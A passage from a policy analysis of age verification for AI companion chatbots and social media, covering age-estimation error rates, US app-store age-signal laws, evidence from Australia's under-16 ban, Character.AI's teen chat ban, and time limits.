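### Accuracy in a test and accuracy in use

NIST and the Australian trial measured how well software judges the ages of people who are not trying to fool it. But people excluded by an age gate have a reason to get around it. They can lie about their age, borrow someone else's account, document or face, or present a false image to the camera. Many companies in the Australian trial had defences against fake images. *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation on NIST's age tests, shows that the tests do not cover such defences or what a service should do after an uncertain result. A child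 who evades the check is a false acceptance in practice but is not counted in the software's error rate.

Operators can also misuse good software. The Australian trial found that some businesses did not know how to adjust their buffer, and that some systems returned a yes or no without indicating how uncertain it was. An operator that treats "probably over 18" as proof of age will let in many 17-year-olds, even if the algorithm did well in NIST's tests.

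Some users may never face a proper age check. A system that infers age from an account's history cannot work for someone without an account. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out.

Even an operator has difficulty measuring how often its age check is wrong, because users report some errors more than others. Adults who are wrongly restricted will often complain or appeal, while minors who are wrongly accepted will usually keep quiet because they wanted access. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore tend to overestimate the share of errors that are false rejections, and may loosen a check that already lets in too many children. To find the real error rates, it would have to verify the ages of a random sample of users, including those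 who had passed. OpenAI has not said whether it does this.

### What the error rates mean for a million users

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a million users, 10% of them minors, and its age check catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The check's accuracy rates are invented, but the share of minors is realistic for ChatGPT. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, and reportedly about 100 million weekly users were under age earlier that year.

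The check flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses the other 10,000. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. A third of the 135,000 people it flags are adults, even though it is wrong about only one adult in twenty, because adults outnumber minors nine to one.

The balance changes with the share of minors, even if the check is exactly as good:

| Minors among a million users | Minors flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Minors as a share of everyone flagged |
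|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 30% | 270,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 89% |

If a workplace assistant has few young users, most of the people its age check flags would be adults, and the operator would face many complaints for each child it protected. Nearly everyone flagged on a character app popular with teenagers would be a minor, but the check would miss another 30,000 minors. A regulator who wants to protect the most children should probably worry more about the character app, even though its check would look more precise.

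A single accuracy figure is misleading because an operator can be right about most users without identifying any minors. If 10% of users are minors, the check classifies about 94.5% of users correctly, and treating everyone as an adult would be correct for 90%. If 2% are minors, the check is correct for 94.9%, but treating everyone as an adult would be correct for 98% while protecting no children.

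Appeals let some wrongly flagged adults regain full access, but they also let some minors through. If two thirds of the 45,000 adults flagged as minors verify their age, the other 15,000 stay in the restricted version because they cannot or will not do so. If a tenth of the 90,000 flagged minors appeal with a selfie and 30% of those pass, 2,700 more minors get adult access, raising the total from 10,000 to 12,700.

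If the operator instead made the check strict enough to catch 98% of minors, but it also flagged 20% of adults, it would miss 2,000 minors rather than 10,000 and flag 180,000 adults rather than 45,000, before any appeals. That is about 17 more adults flagged for each extra minor caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the flagged adults. On ChatGPT they would keep a restricted version and could appeal, while under the GUARD Act they would lose their AI companion until they could prove their age.

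## Can app stores and operating systems supply the age check?

App stores can check the ages of people who download apps, and Texas already requires them to. The store checks each new customer once, then gives apps an age signal, a bracket such as 13 to 15. Users don't have to send a passport to every chatbot operator, and operators may not need their own check for app users. Similar laws in Utah, Louisiana and Alabama start in 2027. California will also require phones and computers to pass on an age, but nobody has to check it. In all five states, a teenager can generally avoid the signal by using a chatbot's website instead of its app.

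### The App Store Accountability Acts

The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) requires an app store to do four things:

1. verify, when someone opens an account, whether they are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult
2. link a minor's account to that of a parent or guardian
3. obtain the parent's consent for each app the minor downloads and each purchase
4. let an app's developer see the user's age category and whether a parent has consented

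Texas's app store act requires stores to verify age with a "commercially reasonable" method but does not define that phrase (Morrison Foerster, *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). A federal judge blocked the act in December 2025, but an appeals court let Texas enforce it from late May 2026 while a free-speech challenge continues (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026).

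The other three acts are broadly similar, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). The Louisiana entry below also draws on Alston & Bird's *Louisiana Delays App Store Accountability Effective Date to July 2027* (2026).

| State | Start | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 28 May 2026 | Checks on new accounts only |
| Alabama | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general must write the rules for checking age |
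| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Parent states a minor's age; existing accounts included within a year |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | Also covers apps for other connected devices |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Age declared when a device is set up; no parental consent |

Alabama may not be ready. Its attorney general has to adopt rules on how stores verify age (Stauss, LexBlog), but was still asking parents for their views on 20 November, six weeks before the start date (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*).

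Utah's act may be hard to enforce. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) leaves enforcement to harmed minors and their parents, who can win at least $1,000 per violation. But they can sue only over a short list of prohibited acts, which includes enforcing terms of service against a minor without a parent's consent but doesn't include failing to check a user's age.

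Texas lets minors download some crisis hotline apps without a parent's consent. Utah and Louisiana had similar exemptions but removed them in 2026. Alston & Bird suggests that Louisiana was responding to the argument that exempting some types of app amounts to regulating speech by its content. A suicidal 15-year-old in Utah or Louisiana will need a parent's approval to install a crisis app, although they can still contact 988 directly.

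### California's declared ages

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 as AB 1043, puts the main duty on operating system makers. Under the amended text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of a device's main user during account set-up. It then gives app stores and developers the user's age bracket, one of the same four that Texas uses.

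Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* explains that the operating system company does not have to verify the user's age, and that the age signal depends solely on what the account holder enters. The account holder is supposed to be an adult, but the act doesn't require anyone to check that either, so a 15-year-old who sets up their own phone can claim to be 30.

Asking for a date of birth during phone setup is still somewhat better than asking inside a companion app. A parent is more likely to be present when a child gets a first phone, and a ten-year-old may not yet have a reason to lie. If the family enters the true date, the age bracket can stay correct as the child grows up.

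*Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025) calls this approach "privacy-first" because apps receive only an age bracket that does not identify the user. The Senate removed parental controls that were in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025).

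The age signal is hard to reconcile with Adam's Law. California's draft rules on determining age reject a user's own statement, but the signal may only pass on the age a teenager typed into a phone.

### A 15-year-old installs a companion app

Suppose a 15-year-old in Texas gets her first iPhone and opens an Apple Account. Apple requires her to join a Family Sharing group. She could avoid this only by passing as an adult with a credit card or a scan of a government-issued identity document, according to Thurrott's *Apple Now Makes Age Verification Mandatory for Using the App Store* (2026). A credit card can help separate adults from minors, but it cannot show whether a minor is 15 or 16. Her recorded age probably depends on the birth date her family enters.

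When she tries to download a companion app, Apple asks her parent for permission, whatever the app's age rating, and the parent cannot turn these requests off. The store must tell the parent the app's rating and the reasons for it, what personal data the app collects, and how the developer protects that data.

If the parent agrees, the operator learns that the girl is in the 13-to-15 category and has her parent's consent. Apple's tool also indicates how Apple verified her age, according to iClarified, an Apple news site. The operator must use the signal to confirm her age category and her parent's consent, and may also use it to enforce age restrictions, obey other laws and set safety features. It must delete the data once it has verified her.

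The Texas act does not require the operator to change the chatbot. Texas isn't one of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws, so unless another law forbids it, the operator could offer a minor much the same romantic character it offers adults. But it can no longer say it didn't know the user was a minor. The law firm Morrison Foerster warns that this knowledge could trigger duties under federal children's privacy law if the user is under 13, and under teen privacy laws in other states.

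A minor's parent has to consent again if the operator makes a significant change to the app. In Texas this includes a material change to what the app does or how people experience it, so adding a romantic mode would probably count. Utah removed that category in 2026, so an operator there could add the same mode without asking parents, unless it also altered the app's age rating or content description, or made another change on Utah's list. Even in Texas, a parent's refusal may not stop the minor from using the app. Before the Texas act took effect, Google said it would not disable an app if a parent rejected a change, though it would let the developer see the parent's decision.

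Suppose the girl lives in California and gets her phone in August 2027. Her parent enters her birth date during set-up. She can then install the companion app without permission, because the act does not require parental consent. When she opens the app, the operator must request a signal, which shows that she is 13 to 15. The law treats the operator as knowing this even if it ignores the signal.

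Adam's Law then applies, with its time limits and ban on simulated romance. Her parent had less say over the download than a parent in Texas would have, but she gets a more restricted chatbot.

If she had set up the phone herself and claimed to be 18, the operator would receive an adult signal and would have to treat it as the main evidence of her age unless it held "clear and convincing" information to the contrary. The act gives examples of such information, such as an age that a parent entered for a child's subaccount, but doesn't mention what a user says in conversation. Repeated messages about turning 15 might count, but the attorney general or a court may have to decide.

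### Where the signal fails

Browsers are probably the biggest gap for companion chatbots, since many of them work well on a website. The Texas act covers only apps for mobile devices. California legislators considered extending their law to browsers and websites but dropped the idea, according to the digital rights group EFF. If a teenager in California has installed the app, the operator's knowledge of their age carries over to its website, at least when they log in from the same device. A teenager who uses only the website produces no age signal, so the operator still needs another way to check age.

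Utah's act covers pre-installed browsers, so a parent may have to approve a child's first use of one. After that, the child can visit any companion site.

On shared and second-hand devices, the signal may not describe the person typing, because it is tied to the account or the device's main user. In Texas, a child who borrows a parent's tablet appears to be an adult. California's act imposes no liability when someone other than the main user is on a shared device. A second-hand phone may keep its previous owner's age if nobody resets it. For phones set up before 2027, California's act requires the operating system company to offer a way to enter an age by July 2027, but it doesn't require the owner to use it.

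Parents can also enter the wrong age, by mistake or so that a child can use a particular app. California protects operating system companies, app stores and developers from liability for a wrong signal if they made a good-faith effort to comply. Texas protects developers who rely in good faith on the store's information. These protections are fair to a company that has been misled, but they give it little reason to look for errors. Alabama gives stores more reason to look. According to Stauss, a store's protection there depends on reasonable efforts to resolve conflicts between a parent's statement and other age data.

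The signals would not suit every proposed chatbot law either. The KIDS Act would protect users under 17, but the standard age brackets group 16- and 17-year-olds together, so the signal could not separate those the act covers from those it doesn't. The GUARD Act would not accept a typed birth date as proof of adulthood, so California's signal probably could not be used to enforce the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions.

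An age signal and parental consent do not supervise the conversations that follow, even if the signal is correct and the parent is careful. A child whose parent approves ChatGPT for homework may later use it to talk about suicide. Adam Raine's parents say he first used ChatGPT for homework, and a consent request at that point would probably not have alerted them to what they allege came later. Parents can revoke consent, but something else must first give them cause for concern.

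### Who should check age?

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wants app stores to check users' ages, and Google opposes this, according to Biometric Update's *Louisiana sees age assurance legislation battle between Big Social, Big App Store*. Everett says Meta backed Alabama's act. If the stores check ages, Meta avoids much of the cost and some of the blame for mistakes. It would still have some responsibility, because the Texas act preserves any separate duty that social media platforms have to verify age.

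MacRumors' *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas* (2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, tried to persuade the governor of Texas to veto the act. An attempt to pass a similar law in Louisiana failed in 2024 amid heavy lobbying by Apple, according to Route Fifty's *Louisiana becomes third state to pass app store accountability law* (2025). Apple objects that stores will have to collect sensitive personal information, and Google says it has "user privacy and trust concerns". They have a point, since even an adult who wants only a weather app must prove their age. But they also have a commercial interest, because they would pay for the checks, carry the legal risk and perhaps lose sales when a parent refuses a purchase.

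In the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, the act's sponsor said that app stores already boasted of verifying ages, so the act only added a framework and enforcement.

Several conservative groups want the duty placed on app stores because it lets parents decide before a child downloads an app. Casey Stefanski of the Digital Childhood Alliance told Route Fifty that parents "deserve real tools", and the American Principles Project's *Court Clears Path for Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2026) called the Texas ruling a victory for parents who want more control over their children's digital lives. Parental control does not always make children safer. The student group that sued over the Texas act argues that young people have their own right to information, and Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas* (2026) links the group's position to LGBTQ students' fear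 of persecution.

App stores should not be solely responsible for checking the ages of companion chatbot users. A store can check someone once for thousands of apps, which is cheaper and exposes fewer documents than separate checks by each app. But only the operator can see its web users and what they write. Louisiana's rule for conflicting evidence is a sensible compromise. According to Alston & Bird, a developer may rely on the store's age signal unless it actually knows that its own data is more accurate, in which case it must use its own data or apply the lower age bracket.

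### What has happened in Texas

There don't seem to be any published figures on how many people the stores have checked in Texas, how often parents refuse a download or whether minors now use companion apps less.

The act has probably had little effect so far, because it applies when someone opens an account. Apple applies its Texas rules to accounts created on or after 4 June 2026, and Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* gives 28 May as the date after which new accounts qualify. A 15-year-old who already had an account in early May can download apps as before, so the system probably doesn't yet cover most Texan teenagers with phones.

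Apple's tool may also have had early problems. In July 2026 some developers complained that it still reported Texas accounts as ineligible for age signals, though those accounts may have predated the June cut-off. Google has said it does not require developers to use its signals and leaves them to work out their own legal duties. An operator that never requests the signal may be breaking the law, but it will not learn that a particular user is 15.

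## Do age gates keep minors out, and are minors better off?

The best evidence so far comes from Australia, which barred under-16s from holding accounts on ten social media platforms in December 2025. Three months later, fewer children had accounts, but nearly as many were using the platforms as before. Studies haven't shown that children are better or worse off, and so few stopped using the platforms that any effect would be hard to detect. In the United States, age checks for pornography seem to have led many people to use sites that don't check. Character.AI removed open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, but there is little evidence on what those teenagers did next.

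### The Australian ban

The ban covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. These platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, and a company that fails to risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and parents cannot consent to an exception. The law does not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp, and it does not stop a child from watching videos without logging in.

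eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first results of the regulator's own evaluation, which it designed with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, along with one parent of each. It returned to 1,021 of these families in March and April 2026, and the results cover the 803 children who were still under 16.

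| Measure | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most people their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use, among those whose child had used it | 23.3% | 33.3% |

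Accounts fell more than twice as much as use because many children can use these platforms without an account of their own. About a third of children already did so before the ban. Of all the children surveyed, 13% had an account before the ban and none afterwards, but roughly three quarters of that group (10% of all the children) still used a restricted platform, either logged out or through someone else's account.

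Losing an account may still do some good, since a child who watches YouTube logged out cannot post or comment. But the child also loses any protections attached to a teenager's account. A chatbot that works without a login would have the same problem, because the operator would have no account to put a time limit on or link to a parent.

Most children who kept an account did not need an elaborate workaround. Half of them told eSafety that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that gave their age as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 12% had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's identity document, and 7% had used a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country. Errors in age-checking software therefore explain only part of the result, because many children had not faced a check.

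eSafety blames the platforms for this. It also enforces the ban, so it has an interest in that explanation, but outside academics reviewed the report and the children's answers support it.

### What parents knew

A third of parents whose children were using social media did not know it, up from just under a quarter before the ban. Among parents of 10- to 12-year-olds, the share who did not know rose from 35% to 49%. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children in this age group.

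Some children may have started hiding their use. One parent said their child had deleted the apps, then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Other parents may have assumed that the law had worked. eSafety suggests a third possibility, that publicity before the ban had made parents unusually attentive at the time of the first survey.

Whatever the reason, this is a drawback if it lasts. A parent who believes a 12-year-old can no longer use an app is less likely to ask about it, and the child may be less willing to report something frightening. An age gate on companion chatbots could have the same effect on the children who get past it.

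### Why the survey cannot yet speak to wellbeing

Children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress and general wellbeing did not change between the two surveys. But most of the children stayed on social media, so this result doesn't show that keeping them off it has no effect. Use fell by 4.4 percentage points. Even if every child who stopped gained half a standard deviation in wellbeing, which is a generous assumption, the average would rise by only about 0.02 standard deviations. A change that small would almost certainly go undetected in a survey of 803 children.

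The surveys also had no comparison group. The children were a few months older at the second, and the first ran into the summer holidays. eSafety thinks the school calendar may explain why children reported more homework afterwards, and the calendar could also have affected their mood or time online. If social media use normally rises as children get older, the surveys may slightly understate what the ban achieved.

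65% of children said the ban had made no difference, 20% said its effect was negative and 12% said it was positive. Before it began, 44% had expected a negative effect. Some of those who felt a difference described losing touch with friends, while others were relieved to spend less time on their phones. These answers help identify particular harms, but children cannot know how they would have felt without the ban.

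eSafety scheduled further surveys for the middle and end of 2026 and the end of 2027, with the six-month survey looking more fully at exposure to online harm. According to eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*, the project will also track phone use among families who agree to it and link children's answers to education and health records. Those records could show changes that children do not report, although the evaluation will still need a good estimate of what would have happened without the ban.

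### Studies with a comparison group

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a sudden jump in social media use at 16 should show the effect of the law. The researchers surveyed 436 teenagers before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months after.

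The study found no clear jump at 16, but it was far too small to rule one out. The main comparison of daily use included only 49 teenagers just under 16 and 38 just over. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -92 to +83, so the result is compatible with almost any effect. Some of those just over 16 had also been under the ban for a few weeks before their birthday, which would obscure a difference between the groups.

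The simpler figures suggest a modest reduction. Daily use of any social media fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the ban reduced daily use by 18 percentage points. The same calculation gives a reduction of only 8 points for daily use of the restricted platforms, because use fell in both groups. Neither figure is reliable, because the older group included only about 100 teenagers.

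Few teenagers seem to have given up the platforms altogether. Barnes and colleagues report that the share of 14- and 15-year-olds who had used one in the past week fell from 98% to 89%. However, the 89% appears to count as non-users 15 teenagers who had left the study. Without them, it would be about 97%.

Economists found more compliance. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, surveyed 507 Australians aged 14 to 18 in March and April 2026. In the past week, 63.8% of the 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18. The researchers took the older group as a guide to what the younger one would have done without the ban:

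Compliance = 1 − (63.8 ÷ 87.1) = 27%

The compliance estimate depends on the comparison group. Use among Australians rose with age, and the estimate falls to about 21% if the comparison is with 16-year-olds alone, 81% of whom used the platforms. Comparing with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5% of whom had used the platforms, raises it to 35%. The survey has no data from before the ban, so it can't show which comparison is best.

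Underreporting does not seem to explain the low figure for use. Bursztyn and colleagues also asked the question in a way that hid each teenager's true answer but let them estimate the share for the group, and got 64.5%. The two studies more likely differ because they reached different kinds of teenagers. Barnes and colleagues recruited partly through social media advertisements, which would tend to reach families who use social media. Together, the studies suggest that between very few and a third of the affected teenagers had stopped using the platforms.

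### Use after the first few months

Data from devices shows that teenagers' social media use fell sharply at first, but the fall did not last, at least on TikTok. Qustodio, which makes parental control software, found that the share of 13- to 15-year-olds using Snapchat fell by 13.8 percentage points between November and February, to 20.3%. TikTok use fell by 5.7 points, to 21.2%, according to Net Influencer's *Australia’s Social Media Ban Cuts Teen Usage But Fails to Eliminate It*.

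By July, TikTok use in this age group was back to 26%, one percentage point below its level before the ban, and use among 10- to 12-year-olds was higher than before (The Irish Times' *Australian teens returning to TikTok after ban, data shows* (2026)). Device data doesn't rely on children to remember or disclose what they do. But families who install monitoring software are probably stricter than most, and a child may use TikTok on a device the software does not cover.

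Many children planned to keep using social media after the ban. In *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 in the six weeks before it began. Of those who used social media, 25% planned to stop, 34% planned to continue without an account, and 35% planned to get around the restrictions and keep using an account. The remaining 6% were about to turn 16. Teenagers with more symptoms of anxiety or depression were no more or less likely to say they would comply.

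### Did children move to something else?

Children used messaging services more after the ban. In eSafety's survey, the share using them at least daily rose by 12 percentage points, and The Next Web's *Eight months after Australia’s ban, teen TikTok use is down* reports a surge in WhatsApp use in the Qustodio data. Online gaming became slightly more frequent, and Pinterest use rose from 17% to 22%. Some of this may be children switching from banned platforms. Some may also be ordinary change in children's tastes, since use of Reddit, which the ban covers, rose as well.

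A child who moves from TikTok to WhatsApp may be better off talking to friends in a private group than scrolling through videos from strangers, or may be worse off if the group is used for bullying. Researchers would have to measure what happens to the children who switch, as well as how many do.

There is no sign that the ban pushed children towards companion chatbots. eSafety found no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, depending on age group, 23–40% of teenagers said they had spent less time with AI companions since the ban and 8–12% said they had spent more. But this evidence is weak because most of the teenagers still had social media, and a ban that actually removed it might have a different effect.

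### Age checks on pornography sites

Before Australia's ban, several American states required pornography sites to check ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google search data to compare states that passed such laws with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match their earlier search patterns. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

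This is good evidence of displacement, but the fall in searches for the complying site does not show how well age checks work. The site's owner responded to many of the laws by blocking everyone in the state, including adults, which left many people looking for a replacement.

Search data also cannot separate minors from adults. Most of the people who switched could have been adults who did not want to show identification, while minors gave up, or the reverse. Searches are also an imperfect measure of what people do, because someone who types a site's address directly leaves no search to count, and someone who searches for a VPN may never install one. A VPN can also make later searches appear to come from another state, so the data can miss people who use one to get around the age check.

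Britain's rules appear to have had a larger effect. Barnes and colleagues cite figures showing that use of pornography sites there fell by 30–50% after age checks began, while subscriptions to some VPNs rose by more than 1,000%. The fall probably overstates how many people stopped, because British visitors using a VPN can appear to be in another country. The figures also cover all ages. To learn what happened to minors, researchers would have to survey them before and after the checks began, or track their devices with permission, as the Australian studies do.

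VPNs have mattered less to Australian teenagers so far. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, only 2–3% of under-16s who used restricted platforms reported using a VPN. Teenagers do not need a VPN to appear to be abroad if a platform does not ask for proof of age.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

The closest case to an age gate on companion chatbots is Character.AI's self-imposed ban on open-ended chat for users under 18. The company announced the ban on 29 October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. Open-ended chat with characters is what the app is known for. The ban was to take full effect by 25 November. Until then, the company limited these users to two hours of chat a day and said it would gradually reduce the limit.

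Character.AI looked for minors who had given a false age by combining its own age inference model with outside tools, including Persona, which also checks ages for ChatGPT. Under-18s could keep their accounts and still make videos and other content with characters. The company also introduced Stories, interactive fiction in which the user picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot develops. Teenagers can still take part in a fantasy this way, but they have much less room to confide regularly in a character.

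The Character.AI case provides little evidence on whether age gates help. Neither the company nor outside researchers appear to have published figures on how many minors the age checks found, how many passed as adults or how many moved to another chatbot. Even a fall in the number of minors on Character.AI would not show that minors were talking to chatbots less, since they could easily have switched to a rival.

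Some teenagers wrote online that they were distraught at losing characters they had talked to for months. Their distress deserves attention, but people who are upset are more likely to post than people who aren't. Better evidence comes from *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024), which examines how adult users reacted when Replika removed erotic role play in early 2023. Many users felt that their companion had become a different being, and those who felt this were more likely to mourn it.

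Losing access to a companion chatbot can hurt users, at least for a while, and the isolated users whom lawmakers want to protect may suffer most. Character.AI gave teenagers about four weeks' notice and gradually reduced their chat time, which seems kinder than cutting them off overnight, although nobody has compared the two. If Congress passes the GUARD Act, which would freeze existing companion accounts on a single day, operators should at least warn users well in advance and tell them where to find human support.

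### Weak enforcement and slow norms

The best reply to Australia's poor early results is that the platforms had barely applied the ban. In an article accompanying the study by Barnes and colleagues, Louise Holly of the University of Geneva wrote that the law was meant to change platforms' practices rather than children's habits (Sky News' *Worrying study shows Australia’s social media ban has made no meaningful difference* (2026)). On this view, the platforms failed, and we can learn little about the effects of a properly enforced age gate from children who kept using accounts that nobody had closed.

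A fair test is possible only once most under-16s face a real check. eSafety moved towards enforcement on 31 March 2026, during its follow-up survey, so the results could not reflect any later fines or threats. The return to TikTok by July is harder to attribute to timing, but it may show only that platforms had still not changed enough.

The second part of the reply is that social habits change slowly. The Australian government has compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). A law can be worth having even if many teenagers break it, particularly if it makes it easier for parents to say no. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. Children who have never had an account may also miss social media less. A 13-year-old interviewed for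 *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children get around age checks, said that those without social media "wouldn't really care".

Bursztyn and colleagues are more pessimistic. On average, the banned teenagers they surveyed said that 68% of their peers would have to comply before they would, but thought only 30% were complying. Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular. From these answers, the researchers estimate that compliance would settle at around 15% if nothing else changed. However, people don't always predict their own behavior well, and the researchers surveyed teenagers only after the ban. eSafety, which surveyed children before and after, found that they had become less likely to think everyone their age was on social media. Two of the researchers also hold shares in a company that sells digital wellness tools, which could benefit if bans alone seem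 inadequate.

If weak enforcement is the problem, use should fall soon after a platform starts checking everyone's age, and by more than on platforms that don't. Researchers could test this with device data and the dates when each platform tightened its checks. If norms are the problem, better checks might close accounts while children keep finding other ways in. The fairest test of slow change would compare children who turn 13 in 2028, having grown up under the ban, with those who were 13 before it began. If the two groups use social media equally, the norms explanation will have failed.

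Whether minors are better off needs to be tested separately, and only after their use has clearly fallen. In *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) plan to follow young Australians through four rounds of surveys. The surveys could show whether those who stop become less anxious or depressed, but teenagers who stop may differ in other ways from those who don't. A stronger design would compare children whose platforms enforced the ban early with similar children whose platforms enforced it late.

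The argument about norms applies less well to companion chatbots. Teenagers stay on Snapchat largely because their friends are there, whereas a chatbot works just as well if none of their friends use it. An age gate on chatbots could therefore work without a whole class leaving at once. But peers would also do less to reinforce it, since a teenager who talks to a chatbot alone at night may not know or care whether anyone else has stopped.

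## Do time limits and break reminders reduce use or harm?

If a time limit works, a teenager keeps the chatbot but spends fewer hours on it. Experience with gambling and social media suggests that people ignore most reminders, and that limits work better when users choose them. Studies of legal caps on gaming have found conflicting results on whether children played less. Adults who cut back on social media feel slightly better on average, but there is less evidence on children. No one seems to have published a trial of a break reminder or a time limit on a companion chatbot.

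The measures differ mainly in who can lift them:

| Measure | Who can lift it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | The user, by ignoring it | California's SB 243 |
| Soft limit | The user, by entering a passcode or waiting | TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers |
| Parental default | A parent | Adam's Law; Virginia's limit on social media |
| Legal cap | No one | China's limits on gaming |

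### Reminders and soft limits

Gambling companies have used pop-up messages for much longer than chatbot operators. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied one that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine, using two samples of 800,000 sessions each. Of the gamblers who saw a plain message, 0.67% stopped playing. A second version added that few people play that long and that the odds do not improve with time, and 1.39% of those who saw it stopped. The better wording roughly doubled the share who stopped, but almost 99% still carried on. Like SB 243's three-hour reminder, the message reached only people who had already been in a session for a long time, and they may be the hardest to persuade.

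TikTok's limit for teenagers was a little stronger. Users under 18 had to enter a passcode to continue after 60 minutes, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that in TikTok's own tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%. Kentucky's attorney general quoted these figures from internal documents in a lawsuit against TikTok, and so had reason to choose unflattering ones.

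According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit also alleges that TikTok judged the limit first by whether media coverage improved public trust, and did not count a fall in teenagers' screen time as success. The company allegedly planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. If this is true, TikTok had little interest in making the limit work, so the limit's result may understate what a better soft limit could do.

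People who want a limit seem to benefit more from one. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. The researchers gave a random group a tool for setting their own daily limits on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The tool was optional, and 89% of the group used it. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these apps than the control group, a reduction of about 16%. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests that they valued the restraint.

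Allcott and colleagues' tool was often harder to override than TikTok's. Some participants could extend a limit immediately, but others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. A delay gives temptation time to pass while leaving the app available to someone who needs it. The 16% reduction is an average across all these versions, so it doesn't show how well an easily dismissed limit works. The surveys also helped people choose limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect the tool would have had a smaller effect without this help.

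A teenager who gets a break reminder from a chatbot without asking for it is in much the same position as TikTok's users. Letting people set their own limits is more promising for adults, particularly those who already think they use a chatbot too much. Allcott and colleagues suspect that adolescents would have little interest in setting limits, because they may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them.

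A uniform limit also fits some people badly. The researchers estimate from the experiment that self-control problems add an average of 48 minutes a day to social media use, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If the effect on chatbot use varies as much, a two-hour cap will not help someone who means to stop after half an hour but regularly stays for 90 minutes.

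### Limits that only a parent can lift

The closest precedent for California's time limits is Virginia's SB 854, which limits under-16s to one hour a day on each social media service unless a parent consents to a longer or shorter limit. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but platforms had 30 days to correct a violation, so the state could not have sued them before 31 January.

On 27 February, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) blocked enforcement of Virginia's social media time limits at the request of NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube and Reddit. The judge held that Virginia could not use a default limit to keep minors from lawful speech until their parents agreed. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reports that an appeals court voted 2–1 in August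 to leave the block in place while it considers the case. One judge suggested at a later hearing that he would side with the lower court, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits*. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Virginia's limit has therefore produced no useful data on teenagers' behaviour. Adam's Law uses the same mechanism and could face the same objection before anyone has measured its effects. Character.AI temporarily set a two-hour limit for under-18s, but it doesn't appear to have published how the limit affected their use.

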